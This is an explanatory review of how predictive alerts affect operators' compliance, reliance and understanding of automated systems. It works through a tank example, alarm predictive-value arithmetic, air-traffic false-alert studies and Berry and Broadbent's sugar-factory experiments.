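# How predictive alerts shape operators' mental models of automated systems

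## What is there to learn about a system, and what does a predictive alert tell you?

A predictive alert is a signal that a system will probably reach an unwanted state within a certain time. Cockpit displays warn pilots that a nearby aircraft is on a conflicting path. Software in a chemical plant can list the alarms due in the next minute. Some of these warnings include advice on what to do. The operators who receive them are people who monitor an automated system and can intervene, whether they work in a plant, a cockpit or a hospital, or supervise an AI agent.

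A predictive alert can help the operator deal with the immediate problem. It may also teach the operator something about how the system behaves, which matters most when an alert is missing, wrong or late. The main question about predictive alerts is whether they teach this or only train people to respond to the alert. To answer it, we first need to establish what the operator's job is, what there is to learn about the system, and how to tell whether an operator has learned it.

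### Monitor, anticipate, intervene

In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) borrow the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's tasks: command the system, monitor it to make sure it performs as required, and identify and correct what goes wrong. Predictive alerts support anticipation, which comes between monitoring and correcting.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why monitoring an automated system is hard. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so alarms are needed. The operator is then supposed to notice if the alarm system fails, but by that time has stopped looking. An unskilled person cannot do the monitoring either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that such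 a person would not know what to look for and would be useless if a takeover became necessary.

Operators anticipate what a process will do using knowledge they build up while they work. According to Bainbridge, an operator in active control remembers the results of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, and manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Automation also hides developing faults. A controller that compensates for a fault keeps the readings near their targets, so the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the automatic system should also watch for unusual movement in the variables, which is close to a specification for a predictive alert.

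Intervening takes skill too. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching the process may now control it like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the process must be controlled better than usual.

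### Three things an operator can learn

An operator's mental model is an internal account of how the system behaves, which the operator uses to explain and predict that behavior and to choose actions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, adds that a good model also covers the system's limits and boundary conditions. The "system" can be either the process or the automation that runs it or reports on it, and an operator can know a lot about one and little about the other.

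Knowing the process means knowing the system's dynamics, or how its state changes over time and in response to actions, including delays, accumulation and side effects. People find this hard to learn even without automation, and a later section explains why. They need this knowledge for dynamic decision making, which Groesser, in *Mental Model of Dynamic Systems*, describes as assessing and choosing among alternatives at different times while the system they are managing keeps changing.

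Knowledge of the automation covers its habits and limits: which inputs it uses, what sets it off, where it tends to be wrong. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, keep this apart from knowledge of the domain, and they give an invented but useful case. An AI system flags an anomaly in a manufacturing process. The engineer understands that a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise triggered the flag. She also knows the building, and this looks like somebody opening the windows in winter, which does not affect product quality. She dismisses the alert, correctly. With only the first piece of knowledge she would know why the flag appeared but have no grounds to reject it. (Holstein and Satzger add a further model, of the person's own strengths relative to the AI's, which gives her the confidence to overrule it.)

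An operator can also learn an alert-response rule, such as "when this alert appears, do that." Such a rule can work very well even if the operator doesn't understand the system's dynamics at all. Jens Rasmussen drew the underlying distinction, between signs and symbols, in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (1983). As Johnson outlines it in *Rasmussen*, a sign activates a stored pattern or action, while a symbol is something a person can reason with. The same red light can be a sign to one operator and a symbol to another.

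Rules are sometimes useful. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen explicitly aim for interfaces that don't force people to think at a higher level than the task demands, and Bainbridge thought overlearned responses could give operators more time when a failure develops fairly fast. But a rule doesn't indicate the conditions under which it holds.

### What each signal conveys, with a tank as the example

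Suppose the liquid in a tank is at 60 cm and rising 2 cm a minute. The tank overflows at 80 cm, so the overflow will begin in ten minutes if nobody acts. The operator can close an inlet valve. The table lists four kinds of signal that could help, ordered by how much of the operator's work each one replaces.

| Signal | What the operator gets at the tank | What the operator still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
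| Alarm on a present state | "Level above 64 cm" | Where the level is heading, how fast, what to do |
| Predictive alert | "Overflow expected in 8 minutes" | The cause, what to do, how long the remedy takes |
| Forecast display | A curve that climbs from 64 cm to the rim, with the time to limit | What to do, and how the curve would bend afterwards |
| Intervention guidance | "Close the inlet valve" | Why that works, and when it will not |

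An operator can watch the projection change on a forecast display, whereas an alert is either on or off. Intervention guidance ranges from a list of options to one prescribed action. Bainbridge cites four types of advice, about underlying causes, relative importance, the actions available and how to carry them out, and the operator learns different things from each. The order in the table is therefore only rough. An operator who is told only to close the valve knows what to do, but learns less about the state of the tank than one who sees the forecast curve.

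All of these signals give the operator incomplete information, and so does the absence of a signal. Moses and Shamo use the example of a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows that the fluid has not fallen below the critical level, but not whether it is leaking. If the light might be broken, the driver cannot be sure of the fluid level either.

A predictive alert has a lead time, which is the time between the alert and the event it predicts, and a positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that the event would follow if nobody acted. If 100 alerts sound and 70 of the tanks would have overflowed, the positive predictive value is 70 per cent. Operators struggle to estimate this value from experience, because someone who closes the valve at every alert never finds out which alerts were false. Once the valve is shut, a tank that was going to overflow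 looks much the same as one whose inflow was about to stop by itself. Operators still develop habits of compliance (acting when an alert sounds) and reliance (taking no action, and often not checking, because none has sounded), which the next section covers.

Now give the tank an alert with 8 minutes of lead time. At 2 cm a minute it sounds 16 cm below the rim, at 64 cm. Suppose the valve takes 4 minutes to act and lets the full flow through until then. The level at which the rise stops is

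level at the alert + rate of rise × valve lag = 64 + 2 × 4 = 72 cm.

That leaves 8 cm to spare. An operator who closes the valve when the alert appears is acting correctly, and can keep doing so for years.

Then the valve ages, or somebody replaces the actuator, and the lag grows to 10 minutes. If the operator still closes the valve when the alert sounds, the water would rise to 64 + 2 × 10 = 84 cm, 4 cm more than the tank can hold, so the tank spills for two minutes. The alert still sounds at 64 cm and still correctly predicts that the tank will overflow in 8 minutes if nobody acts. But closing the valve at the alert prevents a spill only if the lag is no longer than those 8 minutes. With a 10-minute lag, the operator has to act at 60 cm, two minutes before the alert sounds. Operators need to know the lag to see that the alert now comes too late.

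The operator could have seen the lag every time they closed the valve, because the level kept climbing for four minutes afterward. But they could have learned it only by continuing to watch after they pressed the button, and their record would have been the same whether or not they did.

The tank also shows why knowledge of the automation is a separate matter. The alert could sound because the level has reached 64 cm or because overflow is 8 minutes away. When the tank fills at 2 cm a minute, nobody can tell which, since both happen at the same moment. If it fills at 4 cm a minute from a low level, the two designs sound the alert at different levels. A predictive alert sounds at 48 cm, and with the original 4-minute valve the level stops rising at 64 cm. A fixed trigger at 64 cm leaves 4 minutes, and the level stops exactly at the rim. An operator who believes the alert always gives 8 minutes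 would wrongly think the second case left a comfortable margin.

### How researchers find out what an operator learned

Researchers cannot see a mental model, so they have to infer it, and they disagree on how. In a workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) sort the methods into interviews and open questions; thinking aloud and "teach-back", in which the person explains the system to someone else; comprehension scales and prediction tests; and drawing or card sorting. They warn that results are hard to compare because each method rests on its own assumptions about what counts as a mental model.

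The most direct check is an unaided test, which removes the alert or guidance to see what the operator does. At the tank with the 4-minute valve, a competent operator without an alert closes the valve at 72 cm or lower. Passing does not prove that the operator understands the tank, because someone who noticed that the alert always came at 64 cm can replace the rule "close the valve when the alert comes" with "close the valve at 64 cm".

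Unfamiliar faults avoid this problem. If the valve is slower or the inflow is faster, the memorised number fails, but knowledge of the dynamics still works, provided the operator can find out about the change. Bainbridge reports that training people to recognise faults does not equip them to deal with unknown ones or to choose corrective actions, so being able to name a fault from its pattern is weak evidence that an operator understands the dynamics. Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023), in *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, complain that current assessments ignore operators' cognition and cannot predict how they will respond to novel situations.

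Asking people to predict what happens next takes less effort, and the questions can be very precise. "If you close the valve now, at 64 cm, where will the level be in four minutes?" has a right answer, 72 cm. Wrong answers are informative too, since someone who says 64 has left out the delay altogether. Verbal explanations can cover more of what a person knows, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes eliciting them through structured interviews and probing questions while people work. But it is easier to give a good explanation without understanding the system than to make a correct prediction without understanding it. Bainbridge thought that operators who learn theory in a classroom without practice will probably not understand much of it or remember it when they need it, yet some of them could presumably recite it the next day.

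Eye movements offer a way to study operators' mental models that does not depend on what operators can put into words. In *Metrics for objectively assessing operator training using eye gaze patterns*, Shahab, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) assume that operators look at the variables they believe to be causally connected to the situation, and that experts look for information about change over time. They derived two measures of a novice's progress from the gaze of ten participants over 486 tasks, and they report that the measures can quantify learning. *Quantifying situation awareness of control room operators using eye-gaze behavior* (2017) used a simulated ethanol plant to test a measure based on entropy, which is roughly how scattered the gaze movements are. The review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) cites eye-tracking work in which process operators struggled to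 follow trends over time, and takes this as a sign that they did not fully understand the effects of their control actions.

Alerts make gaze a less reliable measure of what an operator understands, because they draw people's eyes. An operator may be looking at the right variable because it is flashing.

### Good performance with the alert on

*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) describes earlier work that used performance as the indicator of how accurate a person's mental model was. Similarly, Holstein and Satzger find that research on decision support more generally typically evaluates the effect on decisions and leaves aside how people's understanding develops.

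This inference fails in the tank example. One operator knows the lag, and the other knows only to close the valve when alerted. As long as the lag stays at 4 minutes, both stop the level at 72 cm every time. Further successes won't show which operator knows the lag, because both act the same way in every case they meet.

*Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, by Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 61 chemical engineering students diagnosed faults in a simulated distillation unit, with ordinary alarms and with early warning of the alarms to come. With early warning the students answered sooner, after 124 seconds on average instead of 144, but they were no more accurate. The mean score was 0.648 with the warning and 0.701 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anyone who had measured only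 speed would have reported a clear benefit and might have assumed that it came from better understanding.

The results for the weakest third of the students are more worrying. Early warning raised the share of their mouse clicks that went to variables in alarm from 56 to 70 per cent, but their accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The researchers picked out this group of 20 afterwards by total score, so the size of the drop may not hold up elsewhere. But the result shows that people can look where the alert points, answer faster, and still not know what is wrong.

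The opposite mistake is also possible. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays may struggle seriously when those displays disappear in an emergency. A poor score on an unaided test may therefore come partly from suddenly losing a familiar tool and partly from never having understood the process. To separate these causes, an experimenter needs a comparison group that learned the same system without the alert. Ideally, both groups would also answer questions about what happens next, without touching the controls.

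## When do operators follow alerts, and when do they stop watching?

An operator who closes the tank's valve at every alert and reads a newspaper between alerts has two habits, and either can change without the other. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, the industrial engineer Joachim Meyer (2001) suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. He explained the distinction more fully in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), using the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heat when the light comes on, and relies on the light by leaving the heat off while the light is off, perhaps without checking the temperature.

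In principle, how readily a pilot complies with the light should depend on its positive predictive value, while how far the pilot relies on it should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of silent periods that are free of trouble. The same alert can score badly on the first measure and very well on the second.

### Most alerts can be false while silence is nearly always safe

Suppose software checks a plant once in each of 10,000 intervals, 100 of which would lead to trouble if nobody acted. The software gives an alert in 90 per cent of those 100 intervals and in 5 per cent of the other 9,900.

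| | Trouble would follow | No trouble | Total | Share leading to trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| Silence | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.1% |

The general formula is

positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of all intervals that would lead to trouble. Here that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. The detector is not bad. Trouble is just so rare that 5 per cent of the calm intervals outnumber 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to about 0.9 per cent with no loss of detection.

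An operator who responds to every alert makes 6.5 responses for each real case. If each response loses one minute of production and always prevents the trouble, responding to every alert saves production time only if the trouble would lose more than 6.5 minutes. Checking the plant when there is no alert is much less worthwhile, because it takes about 940 checks to find one case that the software missed. So if trouble loses 100 minutes of production and a check loses one, the operator should respond to every alert and not check the plant at other times.

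This calculation leaves out what the operator learns by looking. Someone who looks only when an alert sounds sees 585 of the 10,000 intervals, about 6 per cent. These are unrepresentative because trouble is coming in 15 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent of all intervals. The operator sees hardly any normal running, and so gets little sense of how much the readings vary when nothing is wrong. They also never see the ten cases the software misses, which somebody would have to notice without an alert.

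### Why better operators receive worse warnings

The calculation took the 100 dangerous intervals as given, but operators can act before an alert sounds. Meyer and Bitan point out in *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (2002) that acting early changes how often there are events that should trigger a warning, and so changes the warning's predictive value. In general, that value falls as operators get better. Meyer and Bitan show this with an example of yes-or-no warnings about yes-or-no events and with an experiment using a process control task.

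Suppose a skilled operator spots and prevents 80 of the 100 problems before the software can react, leaving 20 dangerous intervals and 9,980 calm ones. The same detector now produces 18 true alerts and 499 false ones, so about 3.5 per cent of alerts are true. The total number of alerts falls only from 585 to 517, even though there are 80 per cent fewer problems.

At the tank, such an operator would reduce the inflow at 50 cm and rarely let the level get near 64 cm. Most of the remaining alerts would come from things like a faulty sensor. This operator would have to respond to about 29 alerts to deal with one real case, compared with 6.5 for a colleague who waits for the alert, and so has better reason to ignore them. A manager who ranked the two by how many alerts they ignored could easily get the order wrong. The manager could also wrongly conclude that the software was worse at the first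 operator's plant.

### Do false alarms affect reliance too?

If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would make people slower to act on alerts but would not affect what they do when there is no alert. Misses would make people watch the process more closely but would not affect how they respond to alerts. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who tracked a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge and pressing a key if its value left a permitted range. The range changed on every trial, so checking the gauge took some mental arithmetic.

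Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded for a failure, participants responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Participants with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds. They still agreed with 93 per cent of its true alarms but only 35 per cent of its false ones, so Dixon and colleagues infer that these participants were checking the gauge before answering.

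But false alarms also affected reliance. In the third group the alarm caught every failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they apparently kept watching it. Their tracking was poor even in the seconds before any alarm or failure, with an average error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. The group with the miss-prone alarm had an average error of 182, and the difference between the two faulty alarms was not statistically significant.

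Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may lower trust in the whole system. Frequent alarms also interrupt the other task. Or participants may have checked the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, which would have been sensible because 72 of that group's 80 trials had one. But checking in advance should have made their responses faster, and they were slower.

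The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the two habits are not fully independent. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't settle whether they come from one underlying kind of trust or two. Each group had only eight people, and a failure rate of one trial in two is far from what most operators encounter at work.

Eye tracking supports the same conclusion. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared pilots of simulated drones who had no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was 60 per cent reliable and prone either to false alerts or to misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study shifted the pilots' gaze toward the raw readings and away from their other tasks. So frequent false alarms can make people watch the process more. Neither experiment tested whether people learned anything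 from the extra watching.

People also don't always discount a poor warning. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students doing a visual detection task partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), Maltz and Meyer found that participants tended to ignore cues of low or no validity and rely only on highly valid ones. Display layout may explain part of the difference. Meyer's students found a worthless warning especially hard to ignore when the display combined it with the information they were judging, while Maltz and Meyer showed a red or green cue before the numbers appeared.

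### Do controllers stop listening after false alerts?

Many people who work on alarms worry about the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond late or not at all after enough false alarms. Air traffic control is a good place to look for this effect, because its software predicts when two aircraft will come too close and many of the predictions are wrong. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in American centres for cruising traffic were a nuisance, as were 44 per cent of those near airports. The estimate was based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it isn't independent proof that they were right to ignore the alerts they ignored.

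*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports an even more extreme case. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from eleven months in West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false. The paper warns that controllers might start ignoring such alerts, particularly when several alarms share the same sound. It also mentions that the controllers used other tools to anticipate conflicts, including one that checks flight plans against each other. Controllers with such tools could ignore the alert and still know a good deal about the traffic.

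Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect. They write that false alarms do cause it in health care and system monitoring, and that some people had partly blamed it for aircraft collisions. According to their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), they examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from five facilities. For each alert they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. They found that 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true alerts, or more aircraft that came too close.

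Controllers in that study often acted before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic on radar and were evidently using it, so their response to a conflict did not depend much on whether they trusted the alert. This may also be an example of Meyer and Bitan's effect in the field, because if controllers resolve the clear conflicts early, a larger share of the remaining alerts will be false.

The study shows that a high false-alert rate need not lead skilled people to neglect alerts when they can see the process for themselves. But it covered only five facilities, which may differ in staffing or traffic as well as in their false-alert rates. It also doesn't show that controllers will put up with any number of false alerts, since an alert that is right 53 per cent of the time is much better than one that is right 15 per cent.

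### Alarms graded by likelihood

One response to low predictive value is to show operators how likely trouble is. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, but a likelihood alarm has three or more stages, such as green, amber and red, each indicating a different chance of trouble.

In the example of 10,000 intervals, a designer could add a second, stricter threshold that only 1 per cent of calm intervals would cross. If calm and dangerous readings follow bell curves of equal width, as the usual signal-detection model assumes, about 73 of the 100 dangerous intervals would cross it too. Showing these alerts in red and the rest of the original 585 in amber would give 172 red alerts, of which 42 per cent are true, and 413 amber ones, of which 4 per cent are true. The operator could respond to red at once and glance at the readings on amber. With the single alarm, all 585 alerts looked the same,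 and 15 per cent were true.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk cite research in which three-stage alarms reduced the problems of binary ones, and they compare three- and four-stage alarms with a binary alarm. In *Do we really need more stages?* (2019), Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey had participants do two tasks at once and compared multi-stage likelihood alarms with two binary alarms, one with a loose threshold and one with a strict threshold. Only the four-stage alarm and the strict binary alarm improved on the loose one in how well the person and the alarm together told trouble from no trouble. The strict binary alarm also led to the fewest missed cases of any system, although by itself it misses more than the loose one.

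An alarm that misses more cases can still leave fewer missed overall if operators respond to more of its alerts. Suppose they respond to 70 per cent of alerts from the loose alarm, because most are false, and 95 per cent from the strict one. They would then deal with 63 of the 90 cases the loose alarm detects, and 69 of the 73 the strict alarm detects. These response rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that operators catch nothing when the alarm is silent. It is harder to explain why the strict alarm also did better than the four-stage one, which can carry all the same information and more. Perhaps people stop responding to the lower stages.

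Operators can also judge an alarm better if they can check it. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, ran two studies that combined graded alarms with a way to check them, and asked how the demands of checking affect behavior. The two remedies are quite different for learning, because a red or amber light shows the operator how far to trust the alert, which is knowledge of the automation, while checking an alert requires the operator to look at the process.

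### Complacency, automation bias and where people look

Researchers use two terms for trusting automation too much, complacency and automation bias. According to *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), complacency first described pilots who monitored their aircraft's subsystems too little, and researchers now use the term mostly for alerting systems. Automation bias mostly concerns advice. The person follows a wrong recommendation without noticing the error. At the tank, a complacent operator misses the rising level because no alert has sounded. An operator with automation bias closes the valve because the software recommended it, although the gauge plainly shows a falling level.

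People can show automation bias while still thinking for themselves. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) applied a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one of two answers. People needed less evidence to agree with the alarm system than to disagree with it. They also gathered evidence faster when the system was right than when it was wrong, which suggests they were still looking at the material themselves.

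Complacency is harder to establish, because calling monitoring insufficient requires knowing how much would be enough. When it takes 940 checks to find one missed case, an operator who makes none may have correctly judged that checking isn't worth the effort.

Bahodi and colleagues studied how warnings affect people's attention. At Aalborg University in Denmark, participants with little or no experience of such systems supervised simulated robots that followed planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, the software made a randomly chosen robot veer off by 15 degrees. Unless the participant redirected it within six seconds, the robot either stopped or returned to its path on its own. In some rounds, a list beside the map showed an orange warning when a robot left its path, while in the others participants had to notice this on the map. Each person did four rounds of two and a half minutes,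 with three or six robots and with or without warnings. The analysis covers 21 people and excludes one more who preferred to watch the robots without intervening.

With six robots, warnings made participants react about two seconds faster and reduced the median number of robots that stopped completely from two to none. But more than half of the participants said that with warnings they used the map mainly to steer robots back and no longer to check how they were doing. One started out watching the robots but soon found it easier to watch for warning signs. Another lost sight of the other robots while dealing with each warning. Six participants still preferred the map. The researchers did not track eye movements, so these interview accounts show only where participants believed they had looked.

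The warnings also seem to have taken away a chance to learn about the robots. With six robots and no warnings, a median of 18 per cent of the robots that strayed returned on their own, apparently mostly because participants were too slow to step in. In the other three conditions the median was zero. People who redirect every stray robot immediately can't find out how often the robots would have recovered. One participant reported trusting the robots more after seeing them return by themselves, and people generally rated the robots' abilities higher in the rounds with six robots. As at the tank, compliance can reduce what operators learn, even when they are paying full attention.

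### Does reliance show that an operator doesn't understand the system?

Operators who wait for alerts may still understand the process. Suppose two operators look at the tank only when an alert sounds. One ran it by hand for ten years before the plant installed the alert, and knows the valve's lag and what happens when the inflow changes. The other started last month and has never worked without the alert. Both rely on the alert equally, but the veteran knows much more about the process, at least until that skill fades.

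Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, write of "apparent over-reliance". The word "apparent" is useful because an operator might do nothing when no alarm sounds for several reasons. The operator may not understand the process, may reasonably trust a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time when silent, or may have too many other things to do. Each cause would need a different remedy, and more training in how the process works would help only with the first.

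Ignoring an alert is equally ambiguous, since it may or may not reflect a good mental model. In *Unnecessary alarms*, Kass studied drivers' responses to collision warnings. The warning system uses physical measurements, such as the time until the cars would collide. Drivers also consider their own intentions and what they expect other road users to do. A driver who expects the car in front to turn off finds the alarm unnecessary because they have used their mental model to predict how the situation will develop. Another driver might ignore the same alarm only because the last five were false.

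Reliance does reduce the opportunity to learn. That matters a lot to the new operator at the tank, who has no other source of experience, and less to the veteran. It also matters only to the extent that watching would have taught them something. In the Aalborg study, the map held few clues about which robot would stray next, because the software chose at random. Some participants, watching closely, still noticed that the same robot had failed more than once and trusted it less from then on, although the repeated failures were due to chance.

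## Why is it hard to learn how a system behaves?

An operator can watch a process all day and still misunderstand it, because a cause and its effect may be many minutes apart, several causes may act at once, and the automation may cancel an effect before anyone sees it. These difficulties exist even without alerts, but they limit how much an operator can learn from an alert.

### Delays and accumulation

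*Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (Gonzalez and Quesada, 2003) uses the management scientist John Sterman's list of what makes a system dynamically complex: time delays, feedback loops, nonlinearities, and stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, like the water in a tank, and flows are the rates that change it.

Stocks, such as the liquid in a tank, mislead people because they don't rise and fall in step with the flows in and out. Suppose a tank fills at 6 cm a minute and drains at 4, so the level rises by 2 cm a minute. If the operator cuts the inflow to 5, the level keeps rising, but more slowly. An operator who expected it to fall may decide that the valve is broken.

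Delays cause a different mistake. Suppose the water level in the tank is steady at 60 cm, the rim is at 80 cm, and the operator wants 70. They open the inlet far enough to raise the level by 2 cm a minute, but the valve takes 4 minutes to act. After two minutes nothing has happened, so they open it again by the same amount. The level starts to rise at minute 4, rises twice as fast from minute 6, and passes 70 cm at minute 7.5. The operator then undoes both openings, but this also takes 4 minutes to have an effect. In that time another 16 cm of water comes in, enough to reach 86 cm, so the tank overflows. A single opening, reversed at 62 cm, would have stopped the level at 70.

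Sterman calls this kind of error "misperception of feedback." People fail to allow for delays and for actions they have already set in motion. Gonzalez and Quesada cite work by Diehl and Sterman in which many people failed to learn even when they received feedback on outcomes. Drawing on Sterman and the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, they explain that a delay disconnects an action from its outcome, so people have to search their memory for the situation and the action that produced it. The operator at the tank, for example, has done two or three other things by the time the effect of the first action shows.

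Practice helps, but slowly. In Gonzalez and Quesada's task, 64 students ran a simulated water purification plant with 22 tanks and tried to move all the water through before a set of deadlines. They could run only five pumps at once, and each pump needed ten simulated minutes of cleaning after use. The students improved over 18 runs. In preliminary experiments, people processed about 76 per cent of the water on time in their first run and levelled off at about 95 per cent after more than 50 runs.

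As the students practised, their decisions became more like those from their previous run, and students whose decisions were more similar tended to do better. Gonzalez and Quesada think that people learn to recognise situations and reuse what worked before. Someone can improve a good deal that way without learning why those decisions worked. But similarity explained less than a fifth of the variation in performance, so the students may also have been learning other things.

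A system's behavior is also harder to learn when the same reading can have several causes. A rising level reading can mean more inflow, a blocked outlet or a drifting sensor, and the operator cannot tell which from the level gauge alone. Changing one thing at a time would identify the cause, but operators can seldom experiment on a running plant.

### Good control hides the evidence

Bainbridge observed that a controller can mask a fault until it is too late, and this also applies to learning. Suppose an automatic controller holds the tank's level at 60 cm by adjusting an inlet that can supply at most 5 cm a minute. Normal use takes 2 cm a minute. A leak begins and grows by 0.1 cm a minute every hour. For 30 hours the gauge reads 60 cm, because the controller keeps opening the inlet a little further. Then the inlet is fully open, the level starts to drop, and the tank is empty four and a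 half hours later.

The inlet valve's position indicated the leak from the start, but an operator who watched only the level saw no effect for 30 hours as the leak grew. The better the controller, the harder it is to see a disturbance's effect on the variable being controlled. A predictive alert based on the valve's position could have warned the operator a day ahead, but it might not have taught them to watch the valve.

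### The sugar factory

People can also learn to control a system without being able to say how it works. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to run simple computer-simulated systems and then gave them a written questionnaire. The best known of these systems is a sugar factory. On each turn the player sets the workforce, W, from 1 to 12 (in hundreds of workers), and the factory produces an output, P, from 1 to 12 (in thousands of tons):

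P(now) = 2 × W(now) − P(previous turn)

Results outside the range count as 1 or 12. The target is 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counts as a hit. On about two thirds of turns, the program also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons at random. Leaving out that random step, two players who start from 6,000 tons might get these results:

| Turn | Player A: workers | Player A: tons | Player B: workers | Player B: tons |
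|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 12,000 | 800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 6,000 | 900 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 900 | 12,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 6,000 | 900 | 8,000 |

Player A makes the obvious choice of 900 workers for 9,000 tons and always misses the target, while Player B always hits it with almost the same workforce. To understand the difference, a player has to notice that high output on one turn lowers output on the next, which is not how most people imagine a factory. The random step makes this pattern harder to see.

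Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people significantly better at controlling a system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control.

This is good evidence against the claim that a competent operator must have a mental model they can put into words. Player B may know only that 900 workers is about right once output is near the target, but that is enough to run the factory. A supervisor who judged Player B by an interview would underrate them. However, the factory has only twelve states and responds immediately, so people can do well by remembering what worked. The result doesn't show that unspoken knowledge would be enough in a plant with long delays or an unfamiliar fault.

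In later experiments, published in 1988, Berry and Broadbent found that the strength of the link between how well people control a system and how well they can explain it depends on how obvious the relationship is between their decisions and the results. If so, a long delay should make it especially hard for people to put what they know into words, because it makes that relationship less obvious.

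### Did the good controllers simply see less?

The 1984 experiments gave limited evidence that people who controlled the factory better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) reports that nine of the ten correlations were negative, but only one was statistically significant, as was the average of all ten. Some researchers took this pattern to suggest two separate modes of learning that interfere with each other.

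Buchner and colleagues, including Berry, proposed a simpler explanation. The factory has twelve possible outputs and twelve possible workforce sizes, which gives 144 possible transitions. Good controllers reach the target quickly and stay there, so they see only a small share of these transitions, while poor controllers see many more. The questionnaire asked about transitions from across the whole range, which favoured the poor controllers.

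They tested this with 38 students in Bonn, who played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who spent more turns on target had seen fewer different transitions (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more transitions answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students got 56 per cent of the questions right when they had seen the transition during play, and 39 per cent when they had not. The correlation between turns on target and correct answers was only −0.10, too weak to be significant. It was −0.73 among 28 students who had made middling progress, but the researchers had used those same two scores to select them.

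In a second experiment, one group had the same target in all three blocks and another got a new target each time. The second group saw more transitions on average (39.5 versus 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24 versus 9.7). They seem to have learned the factory's limits but little about how it behaved between them. Varied experience was not enough by itself, perhaps because the students never worked towards one target long enough to learn the pattern.

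Buchner and colleagues' explanation implies that an operator who has kept a plant near its set point for years may answer wrongly when asked what will happen next under conditions far from it, because they have never experienced those conditions. An alert that helps operators stay near the set point would narrow their experience in the same way, although none of these experiments included alerts.

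### Learning by controlling and learning by watching

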